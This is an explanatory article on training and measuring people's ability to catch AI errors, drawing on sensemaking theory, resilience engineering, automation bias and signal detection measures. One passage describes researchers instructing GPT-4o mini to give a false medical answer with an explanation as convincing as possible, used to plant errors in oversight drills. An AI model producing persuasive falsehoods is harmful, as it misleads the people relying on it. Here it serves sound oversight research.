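# Sensemaking and resilience training for detecting AI errors: what programmes teach and how results are measured

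## What sensemaking and resilience are, and why people miss a machine's errors

Sensemaking is the effort to understand events by fitting them to an explanation, and revising the explanation when they do not fit. Resilience, as safety researchers use the word, is the capacity of a person, team or organisation to adapt and keep working when something happens that the plan did not cover. Psychologists and engineers developed both ideas by studying people who do difficult work under uncertainty, such as fire commanders, intensive-care nurses and military officers. The ideas now also apply to people who work with AI systems, who have to notice when the system is wrong and respond. Programmes meant to prepare them range from one-line warnings on a screen to a 20-hour course for physicians.

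An AI system drafts a report, a diagnosis or a set of accounts, and a person reads the draft and approves it. The draft is usually right, but a wrong one is worded as confidently and laid out as neatly as a correct one. A reviewer who approves everything will therefore usually be right but will miss every error.

### How people build an explanation and change it

Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how experienced people make decisions, introduced the data/frame theory of sensemaking in 2006 with Brian Moon and Robert Hoffman, according to the *Data-Frame Theory* page of his website. Much of the groundwork was a three-year project for the US Army, which *FOCUS* (Sieck, Klein and colleagues, 2007) describes in detail. "Data" are the facts that a person picks out of a situation. A "frame" is the person's current explanation, which may take the form of a story, a map or a familiar sequence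 of events.

One or two facts are enough to start sensemaking. Sieck and colleagues call these facts anchors because they suggest a frame, and found that people use three or four at most. Once people have a frame, they form expectations, know what to look for next and treat the rest as noise. The information they then find either adds detail to the frame or casts doubt on it.

Different people can therefore get different data from the same scene. Commoncog's *How Experts Sensemake*, an explainer on the theory, retells a case that Klein and other colleagues published in 2007. During a desert exercise, a young Marine sergeant saw an enemy tank take cover and reported a tank. A brigadier general observing the exercise saw the same tank, but he knew that tanks rarely operate alone. He looked where a second one would be, found it, and kept looking until he had located a camouflaged company and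 its command post. A bad frame directs attention just as strongly. The earlier a person adopts a flawed anchor, the harder it is to recover from, partly because people find it difficult to reuse a fact in a new frame once it has anchored an old one.

Sieck and colleagues distinguish six things people do with a frame. An invented example can illustrate all six. An accountant is reviewing a bank reconciliation, the monthly document that explains why a company's own record of its cash differs from the bank's. The company's ledger shows $412,600 and the bank statement shows $431,000. An AI system wrote the reconciliation and attributed the whole $18,400 gap to two outstanding cheques, meaning cheques the company has sent but nobody has cashed. The totals agree to the dollar and the page looks like last month's. Those two facts are her anchors, and her frame is "a normal month".

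She begins by elaborating the frame, adding detail to it without doubting it. One cheque, for $6,900, went to a landlord who always banks late, so she infers that it will clear in early July. She stops at the other, for $11,500 to a printing firm, because the company switched that firm to electronic payment in the spring. This violates an expectation that came with the frame, so she is now questioning the frame.

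She could preserve the frame by finding a reason why the odd fact does not matter, such as the printer asking for a cheque just this once. Sieck and colleagues call such reasons knowledge shields. Some are true, since many oddities in accounts are harmless, but a person who uses one every time can keep a bad frame indefinitely. Or she could compare two frames to work out exactly which lines to read. If the cheque is real, it has a number and the ledger has one entry for the invoice. If somebody entered one payment twice, as a transfer and again as a cheque, the ledger has two entries and the bank statement already shows $11,500 going out.

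She finds the two entries and the transfer. There never was a cheque. The AI system had given that label to a leftover amount, which made the totals agree. Accepting this means reframing. She replaces "a normal month" with "the system closes gaps with items it has not verified", and facts she had dismissed become meaningful, such as the missing cheque number on the printer's line, which she had taken for a formatting slip. Her goal also changes, from signing off June to finding out what she signed off in May. In May's file she finds a $310 item that matches no invoice, and neither a late cheque nor a double entry explains it. She has no frame for it and has to seek one, so she goes back to collecting facts (who entered it, when, whether the amount recurs) until one or two can serve as anchors.

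People do not go through these activities in a fixed order, and they can keep elaborating a frame without ever questioning it. Catching errors depends on that questioning, and Sieck and colleagues have some evidence on who does it. They gave soldiers and civilians a written account of a real problem in Kosovo. After US forces withdrew the armoured escort from a bus that took Serb students to college, the number of riders fell from between 60 and 80 a day to 10. Regardless of experience, 73% of participants recognised the drop as the main problem. Far fewer asked why the students had stopped riding: half of the experts, 23% of the other officers with field experience, 4% of trained novices and 10% of laypeople. The experiment does not show that experts find the right explanation more often, though. Only three participants thought of the actual reason, which was that the students' mothers were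 keeping them at home, and experience made no difference.

An earlier experiment in the same project compared six experts with six novices reading a series of situation reports. Both groups reasoned in the same ways, looking for causes, effects and connections. A mental model is a person's understanding of how something works, which they use to predict what it will do. The experts had richer mental models, so they made more connections and more often doubted the quality of a report. The novices tended to take reports at face value and to dismiss important signals as noise. Sieck and colleagues concluded that teaching novices to "think like experts" would gain little, because novices already try to. With only twelve participants, the evidence for this is weak. If it holds, a reviewer needs knowledge of particular cases more than a general lesson in critical thinking. The project found mixed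 evidence on whether experts are less prone to cling to a first explanation. They considered more hypotheses but also tended to be more confident.

The word "sensemaking" is older than this theory. The organisational theorist Karl Weick made it familiar in 1995, with a more social meaning. *Sensible AI* (Kaur, Adar and colleagues, 2022) sets out the seven properties he gave sensemaking and applies them to people who interpret the output of machine-learning systems. For Weick, people make sense of events in ways that protect their identity and suit the audience they expect. They do it in retrospect, from a few cues that stand out, while other projects compete for their attention. Their own actions help to create the situation they are trying to understand. They also prefer a plausible account to an accurate one, because a plausible account is enough for them to carry on.

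Klein's theory describes how one person reasons back and forth between facts and an explanation. Weick's also includes the influence of people around that person, such as the manager who praises a quick month-end or the colleague who approved the same layout in May. Kaur and colleagues infer from sensemaking theory that people who have a plausible explanation of a system's prediction will not look for the correct one. They support this with illustrative stories, so it remains a hypothesis. If it is right, training aimed at the individual reviewer will not address part of the problem.

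### Resilience as a capacity to keep working

"Resilience" has too many meanings to use without a definition. Woods (2015), a review article that is the usual starting point on terminology, sorts the technical uses into four groups: a rebound to normal after a shock; robustness, or the ability to absorb a wide range of disturbances; a network's ability to stay adaptable over the long run; and the opposite of brittleness. David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University and a founder of resilience engineering, works mostly with the last meaning. A brittle system performs well up to some boundary and then collapses quickly, while a resilient one can stretch past the boundary by changing how it works, as an emergency room does after a mass-casualty event. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2018) calls this ability "graceful extensibility".

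The field's definitions all describe resilience as something a system does. In *Resilience is a Verb* (2018), Woods objects to treating it as a state that an organisation can reach and then keep. The book chapter *The four cornerstones of resilience engineering* defines a resilient system as one that can adjust before, during or after a disturbance to keep performing as required. In *Measuring Resilience*, Hoffman and Hancock (2017) describe resilience as a property that emerges from people and machines working together, and argue that it must be precisely specified and measurable for sceptics to take it seriously.

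Resilience in this sense differs from emotional toughness, the word's everyday meaning. If nobody in a department can still do a reconciliation by hand, the department is brittle, even if a reviewer stays calm when the AI system fails.

Resilience is needed once sensemaking has explained an error. After the accountant in the example explains the false cheque, the accounts are still due on Friday. She holds back the June sign-off and warns the payments team, so that nobody builds on the wrong figure. Then she reconciles the largest accounts by hand and leaves the small ones for Monday. Woods lists similar abilities, drawn from companies that run large digital services: recognising anomalies, coordinating across roles, stopping a failure from spreading, deciding which functions to protect and preparing to recover. Recognising anomalies is also part of sensemaking, so the two subjects overlap,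 and a team that explains failures badly will also be bad at adapting to them.

Woods also describes three ways adaptation breaks down, each with a counterpart in reviewing AI output. A team can run out of capacity because problems arrive faster than it can respond, as would happen to reviewers whose workload was planned for a system that is nearly always right. Groups can work at cross-purposes, as when one department speeds up its approvals while another relies on them as a safeguard. An organisation can also keep an outdated approach despite growing evidence against it, for example by applying last year's checks to this year's model.

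### Why a wrong output gets past a careful reader

Researchers who studied automation in aviation and other fields had named these failures before generative AI existed. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself. It leads to commission errors, where a person acts on a wrong output, as when the accountant posts the false cheque. It also leads to omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the system did not report it. The accountant would make an omission error if the reconciliation came with a list of "items needing attention" that left out a forged invoice, and she never looked beyond the list.

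Complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. A reviewer who checks one output in fifty is not complacent if the system almost never fails and a mistake would do little harm, but checking so few would be reckless if the outputs were drug doses.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias and explained both mainly in terms of attention. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. Both problems affect experts as well as beginners. Simple practice does not remove complacency. Automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and Parasuraman and Manzey think training or instructions cannot prevent it.

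The data/frame theory suggests a further reason. Sensemaking usually starts with an anomaly or uncertainty, and a well-written AI output contains little of either. The reader gets a finished frame and naturally goes on to elaborate it. Varone, Bolici and Crowston (2026) make this argument about generative AI in *From Learning-by-Doing to Doing-Without-Learning*, where they say that fluent, authoritative text lowers ambiguity and so may hide the discrepancies that would have prompted a check. The paper is theoretical, with early support from 16 interviews with university staff and students who use AI to write research software. Nearly all the interviewees stressed verification without being prompted, but one admitted to looking into the code only when the results fail "a sniff test". That test catches output that looks wrong, so it would miss an error like the false cheque, which looked right.

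Experience does not always give reviewers a reliable feel for bad output. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) set two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition. Daniel Kahneman had spent his career showing how intuition fails and Klein showing how well experts use it, and they were surprised to agree on most points. The first condition is an environment regular enough to offer valid cues, which are facts that reliably go together with what the person is trying to judge. The second is long practice with quick, unequivocal feedback. Fire commanders and neonatal nurses meet both conditions for much of their work. People who pick individual stocks do not, because a public cue that predicted a share price would already be reflected in the price.

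Confidence cannot stand in for these conditions, because correct and faulty intuitions feel the same. Kahneman and Klein illustrate this with a puzzle in which someone pays $1.10 for a bat and a ball. The bat is a dollar dearer, and the solver has to find the price of the ball. Ten cents comes to mind at once, but the answer is five. The error rate ranges from about 50% at the most selective American universities to 90% at somewhat less selective ones, although a few seconds of addition would expose the mistake.

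Fluent AI output with rare, unannounced errors may fail both conditions. Its style offers few cues, because the prose is about equally smooth whether the content is right or wrong, whereas a muddled paragraph or a hesitant note in a colleague's work can be a sign of a problem. Cues in the content, like the missing cheque number, may remain, but a new version of the model can make different mistakes, and what the reviewer has learned then goes out of date.

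Poor feedback is probably the worse problem. If, hypothetically, one output in 200 is wrong and a reviewer reads 20 a day, she meets one error every ten working days. If she catches half of them, she learns from about one a month. She finds out about the others only if an audit or a complaint reveals them, and until then she remembers them as correct approvals. Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked environment" for settings in which feedback teaches the wrong lesson. Their example is an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He confirmed his hunches by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease. The errors a reviewer misses similarly make her judgement seem better than it is.

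Some AI-assisted work provides quick feedback. A programmer who runs a good set of tests learns within minutes that the code is broken. Skill can vary even within one profession. Kahneman and Klein report that auditors can be skilled with hard figures such as accounts receivable and much weaker on signs of fraud. Where the job does not provide feedback, a trainer can plant errors in the output and tell people afterwards which ones they missed.

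### The component skills

A person therefore needs six skills to catch an AI system's errors and deal with them.

- Knowing the work. Varone and colleagues argue that novices often fail to recognise an error even when they fully intend to check, because they have no pattern to compare it with. In several studies that they cite, knowledge of the field predicted how well people did with AI, and skill at writing prompts did not.

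- Knowing the system's limits. This calls for a mental model of where the system tends to fail, and the model can be patchy. Sieck and colleagues found that even experts work from fragments, such as rules of thumb and local links between cause and effect. "It invents items to close a gap" is a useful fragment. Kaur and colleagues give a medical one: a diagnostic system may have seen few patients like this one in training, which the explanation on the screen will not reveal.

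- Forming one's own expectation first. Kahneman and Klein describe what happens when people hear a number before making an estimate. Those who first consider whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000 can be expected to guess about $35,000 higher than those who start from $30,000, and they will deny that the number influenced them. (Psychologists call this anchoring, a different use of the word from Klein's anchors.) An AI system's answer could easily have the same effect. The expectation can be rough: "one or two cheques, under $10,000" would have been enough to make $18,400 look odd.

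- Noticing misfit and pursuing it. One of the nurses in Klein's 2007 cases saw that a premature baby lay limp in her mother's arms, though the monitors and blood pressure were fine. She knew how that baby normally behaved and kept watching, and laboratory tests later confirmed an infection. What people do after the first surprise also counts. Sieck and colleagues cite a 1993 experiment by the psychologist Kevin Dunbar in which participants had to work out how genes control other genes, starting from a wrong hypothesis. Those who went on looking for support for it never found the mechanism. Those who set out to explain the inconsistent result tended to find it.

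- Deciding when to check. Nobody can verify everything, and a reviewer who objects to every output catches all the errors at the price of being useless. (Researchers therefore measure how well people tell wrong outputs from right ones, a quantity called d′, separately from their readiness to object.) Varone and colleagues expect people to check more when the task is uncertain or the consequences are serious, and less when they are tired, short of time or working somewhere that rewards speed. A skilled reviewer would put the effort where an error would do the most harm, including on days when the deadline argues against it.

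- Recovering. This covers stopping the error from spreading, finishing the job some other way, and going back through earlier output for the same fault. The organisations that Woods admires review each incident without blame soon after it is over. They do this knowing that the next anomaly will probably look quite different, because what they want from the review is general skill at handling surprises.

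## How to measure whether people catch a machine's errors

The direct way to find out whether a programme has taught people to catch errors is to show them outputs that somebody has already checked and record which ones they reject. Satisfaction forms, quizzes and trust questionnaires take much less preparation, but they measure other things.

### What ratings and quizzes leave out

Hoffman, Mueller, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *Measures for explainable AI*, define satisfaction with an explanation as the degree to which users feel they sufficiently understand an AI system. They warn that people may feel satisfied even when their understanding is piecemeal or flawed. Similarly, people may rate a course on AI errors highly but catch no more errors afterwards than they did before.

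Confidence is a similarly weak measure. Hoffman and colleagues note that people sometimes overestimate how well they understand complex systems, and that having them explain the system in their own words can correct this. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) found that an illusion of competence can also keep people from relying on AI appropriately. A course that raised confidence without raising skill could therefore leave reviewers worse off.

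A knowledge quiz is more objective, but people who understand a system may not perform well with it, and people who perform well may not understand it. Hoffman and colleagues cite an experiment in which people ran a simulated industrial process well with a limited or even incorrect understanding of it. In another, people who drew better diagrams of a system were not better at predicting its behaviour. The accountant with the false cheque could have correctly answered a quiz question about whether AI systems sometimes invent items and still have signed the reconciliation.

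Trust scales come closer to behaviour. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported more trust in an AI system and more willingness to rely on it followed its advice more often (a correlation of 0.425). But following advice is a mistake when the advice is wrong. Participants who used the underlying evidence in their decisions tended to report less reliance on the system, so a course that taught people to look at evidence might lower their trust scores. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on decisions made with AI and concluded that trust and confidence ratings do not necessarily show whether people rely on the right advice.

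Some programmes measure how closely trainees agree with experts, or how well trainees predict what an AI system will do. Both measures are closer to the skill of catching errors, but neither shows whether a person would stop a wrong output.

### Hits, false alarms and the readiness to object

The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong outputs that a person flags as wrong. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of correct outputs that the person flags as wrong. Neither rate means much alone, because flagging every output gives a perfect H of 1 and flagging none gives a perfect F of 0.

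Signal detection theory, from the psychology of perception, combines the two rates to separate skill from readiness to object. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) explains it for airport officers who search X-ray images of bags, and the same logic applies to reviewers. Each output gives the reviewer some impression of wrongness. Wrong outputs give a stronger impression on average, but the impressions overlap because some errors look fine and some correct work looks odd. The reviewer flags any output whose impression exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average impressions from wrong and correct outputs. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold.

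d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) from the middle. Half of the curve lies below the middle, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above it, so z(84%) is about 1, and z(16%) is about −1. The conversion gives more weight to changes near 0% or 100%, where progress is harder, so going from 89% to 99% counts for over four times as much as going from 50% to 60%.

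A d′ of zero means the person flags correct outputs as often as wrong ones and cannot tell the two apart. A c of zero means the person favours neither flagging nor accepting outputs. A person with a positive c needs more evidence before objecting, and one with a negative c needs less.

In a hypothetical example, a reviewer reads 100 outputs, 10 of them wrong, then attends a course and reads another 100, also with 10 errors.

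| | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs flagged, of 10 | 5 | 8 |
| Correct outputs flagged, of 90 | 9 | 27 |
| H | 50% | 80% |
| F | 10% | 30% |
| z(H) | 0.000 | 0.842 |
| z(F) | −1.282 | −0.524 |
| d′ | 1.28 | 1.37 |
| c | 0.64 | −0.16 |
| Correct verdicts, of 100 | 86 | 71 |

The organisers could truthfully report that she now catches 80% of errors, up from 50%, but her d′ has hardly changed. She is much readier to object, and only barely better at telling correct outputs from wrong ones. If her d′ had stayed at 1.28 and she had lowered her threshold until she flagged 27 correct outputs, she would have caught between seven and eight of the ten errors. Telling her to be more suspicious might therefore have raised her catch rate nearly as much as the course did.

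The number of correct verdicts is also an unreliable measure, because a reviewer who approved all 100 outputs without reading them would score 90 and catch no errors. The fall from 86 to 71 therefore doesn't by itself show that error detection got worse. Raees and Papangelis found that this kind of accuracy was the most common measure, used in 16 of their 22 studies.

Chance can strongly affect the results of small tests. Someone who catches half of all errors on average will catch eight or more out of ten about once in every 18 tests, so the apparent gain in H might not be real. In some tasks, d′ also varies with the criterion, because its formula assumes that impressions from wrong and correct outputs are equally spread out. Buser had screeners search X-ray images in which threats were sometimes rare and sometimes common, and found that a variant of d′ that allows for unequal spread was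 a more valid measure. The same may be true of AI-written text. Researchers can find out by having reviewers rate how sure they are of each verdict, which shows how the two rates change as the criterion moves.

Measuring the criterion separately also helps decide what to fix. Buser's screeners worked for an hour in a laboratory without losing sensitivity, but their criterion, or readiness to respond, shifted. In a four-month field study at a European airport, screeners' hit rate fell over a long session only when images arrived fast, and they rejected fewer bags overall as the session went on. Buser interprets this as a shift in the criterion. If so, more practice at recognising bombs would not help much, but a lighter workload might.

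### When errors are rare or expensive

One output in ten is a high error rate. Suppose instead that 10 outputs in 2,000 are wrong and the reviewer's H and F stay the same. Before the course she flags 5 errors and 199 correct outputs, so about one flag in 41 is justified. After it she flags 8 errors and 597 correct outputs, so about one in 76 is justified. Her colleagues may well stop taking her flags seriously.

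In practice, H and F would probably change, because people behave differently when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* summarises experiments that compared searches where about 2% of images contained a target with searches where about 50% did. When targets were rare, people found a smaller share of them and raised fewer false alarms, because they were more reluctant to say that a target was there. A classroom test in which half of the outputs are wrong will therefore tend to overstate the share of errors people catch at work.

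Extra false alarms can still be worth accepting. In the 100-output example, the reviewer catches 3 more errors but raises 18 more false alarms, so the change is worthwhile if a missed error does more than six times as much harm as a false alarm. If a false alarm wastes five minutes, a missed error has to do as much harm as losing more than half an hour of work, and most accounting errors would. With 10 errors in 2,000 outputs, catching the same 3 errors brings 398 more false alarms, which raises the threshold to about 11 hours of work. The extra false alarms would then be worthwhile for catching wrong drug doses but not clumsy paragraphs.

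The theory also gives the best threshold for any given error rate and any given judgement of how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If one output in ten is wrong, the neutral setting (c = 0) is best when a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. If one in 200 is wrong, a miss has to be 199 times as bad. An employer who knows these figures can reasonably ask reviewers to object more or less often. Raising d′ is harder, and a training programme should have to show that it does so.

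### Planting errors: the reliance drill

In ordinary work nobody knows beforehand which outputs are wrong, so nobody can calculate H. A tester can make this possible by planting errors in the output. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose that organisations do this routinely in exercises called reliance drills, much as companies send fake scam emails to their own staff. They report no results.

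Investigators first decide how to make the AI system err. The error must not be too obvious, but it must make the advice worse than the person's own answer would have been, because Hunter and colleagues call people over-reliant only if they follow such advice. An investigator can edit the output by hand or instruct the model to mislead. Hunter and colleagues demonstrated the second method by telling OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to give a false answer and make the explanation as convincing as possible. When asked about a breathless woman with a widely split second heart sound, the model gave a narrowed heart valve as the cause. Without the instruction, it usually gave the correct answer, a hole between the upper chambers of the heart.

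The next step is to assess the drill's risks. An unannounced drill during real work gives the most realistic result but could also do the most harm. Managers can time drills to avoid emergencies or let staff suspend a drill. Some settings are too dangerous for any live drill, so the exercise must take place in a separate training environment. Hunter and colleagues give nuclear command and control as the prime example.

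Users pass the drill if they report every mistake. The investigators stop anyone who misses one and flag that person as potentially over-reliant on the AI. In a hypothetical example, doctors use an AI system to draft emails to patients, and about one draft in a thousand contains a small but important medical error. The email software prevents the doctors from sending anything during the drill.

The investigators then check that no planted error has caused harm, and debrief the participants. A participant who fails gets a warning first, then a course if the problem persists. If many people fail, the organisation may have to redesign the work or even withdraw the AI system.

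A drill involves deceiving employees. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that people may become anxious if they think they could be tricked at any moment, and that morale may suffer. Some may switch to AI tools that their employer does not monitor. Others may start rejecting good advice, so the debriefing has to explain that the system is often right. Employers could soften the deception by telling staff that drills take place, but not when.

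A more basic problem is that the pass rule counts only the errors a doctor catches, so a doctor who reported every draft as faulty would pass every drill. The investigators would need to record reports on unaltered drafts too. The rule is also harsh, since a competent doctor who catches 80% of errors would fail a drill with five planted errors about two times in three. And a miss does not prove over-reliance as Hunter and colleagues define it, because the doctor might have made the same mistake without AI.

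Their outline for a randomised trial deals with some of this. At least about 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 difficult questions in an hour. One group would work alone and another with AI advice. A third would get the same advice, except that it would be deliberately wrong on one or two unscored questions, and the students would learn straight afterwards how they had done. An optional fourth group would get the same false advice without the feedback. Comparing total scores would show whether the false advice and feedback had made students reject good advice as well as bad.

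### What airports found with fictional threats

Airports already run a large-scale version of this exercise. Real bombs and guns are very rare in passengers' bags, so many airports use threat image projection, software that inserts a pre-recorded image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray images of between 1% and 4% of real bags. When screeners suspect a prohibited item, they press a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was fictional. If it was, they inspect the bag again without it. The system tests screeners, gives them practice and feedback, and makes targets less rare. Unlike the doctors in the drill proposal, who would see one planted error in a thousand emails, screeners see fictional threats all the time and know that the airport is monitoring them.

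The largest study of how well these scores measure skill, *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025), analysed about 1.2 million fictional threats that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. Reliability is the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences rather than luck. The usual minimum is 0.7 for comparing groups, and a score that has consequences for an individual should reach at least 0.8. Reaching 0.7 took 93 fictional threats per screener in the first half-year and 189 in the eighth, because hit rates had risen so much that screeners no longer differed by much. The data could not show whether hit rates rose because screeners had become more skilled or because they had come to recognise the images.

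These numbers make it hard to grade individual reviewers by planting errors in their daily work. If a reviewer reads 20 outputs a day and one in 50 contains a planted error, she will need 250 working days to see a hundred. The doctors in the drill proposal would each need 100,000 emails to see that many. The number needed depends on how much people differ and how hard the errors are to catch, so it will differ outside airports. But planted errors in live work are probably better for judging a department or a training programme, where many people's results can be pooled, than for judging one person.

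Buser and colleagues also checked the scores against about 1,200 covert tests, in which people working for the airport tried to get real prohibited items past the screeners. The screeners found 79% of the items. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on fictional threats had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. However, hit rates were higher for fictional threats than in covert tests, so a score of 90% does not mean that a screener would find 90% of actual threats.

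One reason may be that some fictional threats look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 of the images. About a third (34%) had a visible flaw or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the software had placed the weapon among loose items in a tray, and 8% when it had placed it in a bag. This matters because screeners could learn to spot bad image editing instead of bombs, and in the European Union a screener whose hit rate falls below a minimum has to take extra training and pass a test before going back to work. Planted errors in AI output could fail in the same way, because a clumsy false sentence in a fluent report would mostly test whether the reviewer notices a change of style. Real mistakes that the system has made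 would be safer material.

The airport data have the same gap as the drill's pass rule, because Buser and colleagues had no usable false alarm rates. The system only counted how many ordinary bags screeners rejected, and many of those bags broke a rule, such as the one on liquids. A screener with a high score may therefore be perceptive or may just reject a lot of bags. Hofer and Schwaninger recommend using d′ and a related measure, A′, for certification and training, rather than the hit rate alone.

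A separate test can fill the gap. *The Impact of Image Based Factors and Training on Threat Detection Performance* (Schwaninger, Bolfing and colleagues, 2008) tested 200 screeners at five European sites, away from the checkpoint. Each of 1,024 bags appeared twice, once with a threat and once without, so the researchers could calculate d′ exactly. Hours of computer-based training correlated strongly with d′, at 0.63, but the researchers did not assign the training at random, and screeners who trained more may have differed in other ways.

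### Taking good advice and resisting bad advice

Much recent research on AI advice instead measures how much the advice influences people's answers. Usually, a participant answers a question alone, sees the AI system's answer, then gives a final answer. Researchers can record how often people who disagreed with the system switch to its answer or, when the answer is a number, how far they move towards it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that reliance is appropriate only if people use good advice and refuse bad advice, so an experiment has to include both kinds.

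Schemmer and colleagues introduced two measures in 2023. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a person switches to the correct answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which a person keeps their correct answer when the AI was wrong. Suppose a reviewer working alone gets 6 of 10 questions right, and the AI gets all 10 wrong. If she keeps 3 of her 6 correct answers after seeing the AI's advice, her relative self-reliance is 50%.

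The measure leaves out the four questions that she got wrong by herself. *Explain To Decide* (2023) justifies such exclusions on the grounds that when a person and an AI system already agree, the final answer does not show whether the person judged the advice at all. The measure therefore covers only whether people resist bad advice when they already know the answer. A training programme that taught people to recognise errors they would otherwise have made themselves could leave it unchanged, though H would capture that improvement.

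Developers often add explanations to AI advice in the hope that people will catch more mistakes. In research on these explanations, it has proved useful to measure separately whether people take good advice and whether they resist bad advice. *Explain To Decide* reports that in the study by Schemmer and colleagues, explanations affected the first but had no significant effect on the second. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that used examples made people more likely to take good advice than explanations that listed the important features of a case, but less likely to resist bad advice than if they had seen no explanation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 40% of the time without explanations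 and 38% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The explanations seem to have made people more willing to follow advice in general, and since most of it was presumably right, the overall rate went up.

*Does More Advice Help?* (2024) notes that cognitive forcing, which means designs that make people think before they accept an answer, reduces reliance on bad advice but also makes people reject more good advice.

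These experiments have two limitations as a guide to workplace training. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 studies used novices, mostly members of the public or paid online workers, and that many tasks were unrelated to what participants knew. Twenty of the studies also had participants answer before seeing the advice, whereas someone reviewing an AI-written report normally sees the finished draft at once. Forming an expectation beforehand is a skill that helps people catch errors, so an experiment that makes everyone do it may overstate how well they would perform at work.

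### Mental models, trust and joint performance

Counting hits and false alarms shows whether people catch errors but not why they miss them. Several measures that Hoffman, Mueller, Klein and colleagues developed for explainable AI (systems that give reasons for their outputs) can help explain the misses.

Hoffman and colleagues list about a dozen techniques for measuring users' mental models. In a prediction task, users say what the system will do with a new case, how confident they are, and why. In a "glitch detector" task, they look for mistakes in an explanation of how the system works. They can also draw a diagram of the system or explain it in their own words, and researchers can calculate what share of an expert's concepts and connections the diagram or explanation includes. Hoffman and colleagues recommend using more than one technique, since people can do well on one and badly on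 another. They suggest that 10 to 12 representative participants are enough. If the quality of participants' mental models matches their performance, later studies can measure performance alone.

Hoffman and colleagues' trust scale has eight statements, which users rate from 1 to 5. Some are positive, such as that the tool works well, and one is about being wary of it. A high score is not always a good sign, because one item reads "I can count on it to be correct all the time", which nobody who understands a fallible AI system should agree with. Hoffman and colleagues stress that both trust and mistrust can be justified, and that a person may rightly trust a system for one task and not for another. They also criticise existing scales, including their own, for treating trust as a fixed state that researchers measure once, at the end. They would repeat selected items during the work, which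 a trainer could use to check whether trust drops after the system makes a mistake and recovers when it does well.

The proposed performance measures cover the person and the AI system both separately and together. The individual measures for the person include how quickly and accurately they predict the system's outputs in ordinary and unusual cases. The joint measures include how many tasks the pair completes in a given time, how many practice cases a user needs to reach a set standard, and how easily the user can correct the system. A reviewer who catches every error does well individually, but the joint result is poor if checking takes her longer than doing the work herself.

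None of these measures has a set pass mark. Hoffman and colleagues argue that thresholds are a matter of policy and depend on the work. They write that a carpal tunnel surgeon with a success rate below 90% might be in trouble, while a spinal surgeon with a rate of 90% would be considered a miracle worker. They add that the errors left when a system reaches 95% may be the more damaging ones. This might not show in an average hit rate, so it makes sense to report H separately for serious and trivial errors.

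### What happens after someone objects

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory to the people whom laws and guidelines expect to supervise AI in high-risk settings. They argue that effective oversight requires people to detect errors reliably and then intervene effectively. They propose describing each overseer by sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c), and they include unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. Unfairness is harder to score because somebody must decide which outputs are unfair before H and F can be calculated. People may reasonably disagree about that, and a decision that looks acceptable alone may be part of an unfair pattern.

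Intervening requires resilience, and measures of resilience are at an earlier stage. In *Measuring Resilience*, Hoffman and Hancock developed an approach through analysis rather than experiment. They intended it to allow comparisons between different systems and fields, and left validation to later work. In *An Empirical Exploration of Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams*, Demir, McNeese and colleagues have since applied the approach to teams of people and software operating simulated drones, studying how team members interact when something novel happens.

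A department that reviews AI output could try something similar but simpler. The organisers would stage a failure, for example by announcing on the last day of the month that the system's reconciliations were unreliable. They would record how long the team took to stop wrong figures from spreading, how much of the essential work it finished on time, and how long it took to return to normal. Repeating the exercise with a different failure would help show whether the team had become more adaptable or had only learned to handle the first one.

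### What a convincing evaluation needs

An evaluation of training needs an untrained control group, preferably one assigned at random. People often do better on a second test because they know what to expect. The airport screeners' hit rates rose over four years, but even with more than a million records the researchers could not tell how much of the rise was due to skill. If the control group also knows to look for errors, the comparison will show what training adds beyond alertness. An extra group that sees the same planted errors without teaching, like the optional fourth group in the drill proposal, would separate the effect of the course from that of practice.

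Both groups should review wrong and correct outputs, and the researchers should publish H and F alongside d′ and c. Trials of an AI course for physicians have planted errors in this way to see whether doctors would follow faulty advice. Wrong outputs should be fairly rare in at least part of the test, since people search differently when half of what they see is faulty. Rarer errors require a longer test or larger groups. If one output in 20 is wrong, a participant has to read 200 outputs to see ten errors.

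The test should include some kinds of error that the training did not cover. If a course teaches accountants that an AI system invents cheques to close a gap in the accounts, the test might also include an invoice assigned to the wrong year. Catching only the invented cheques would show that trainees remember the lesson, while catching the invoice would be evidence of transfer, the ability to apply training to new problems. They will need that ability when the next version of the system makes different mistakes.

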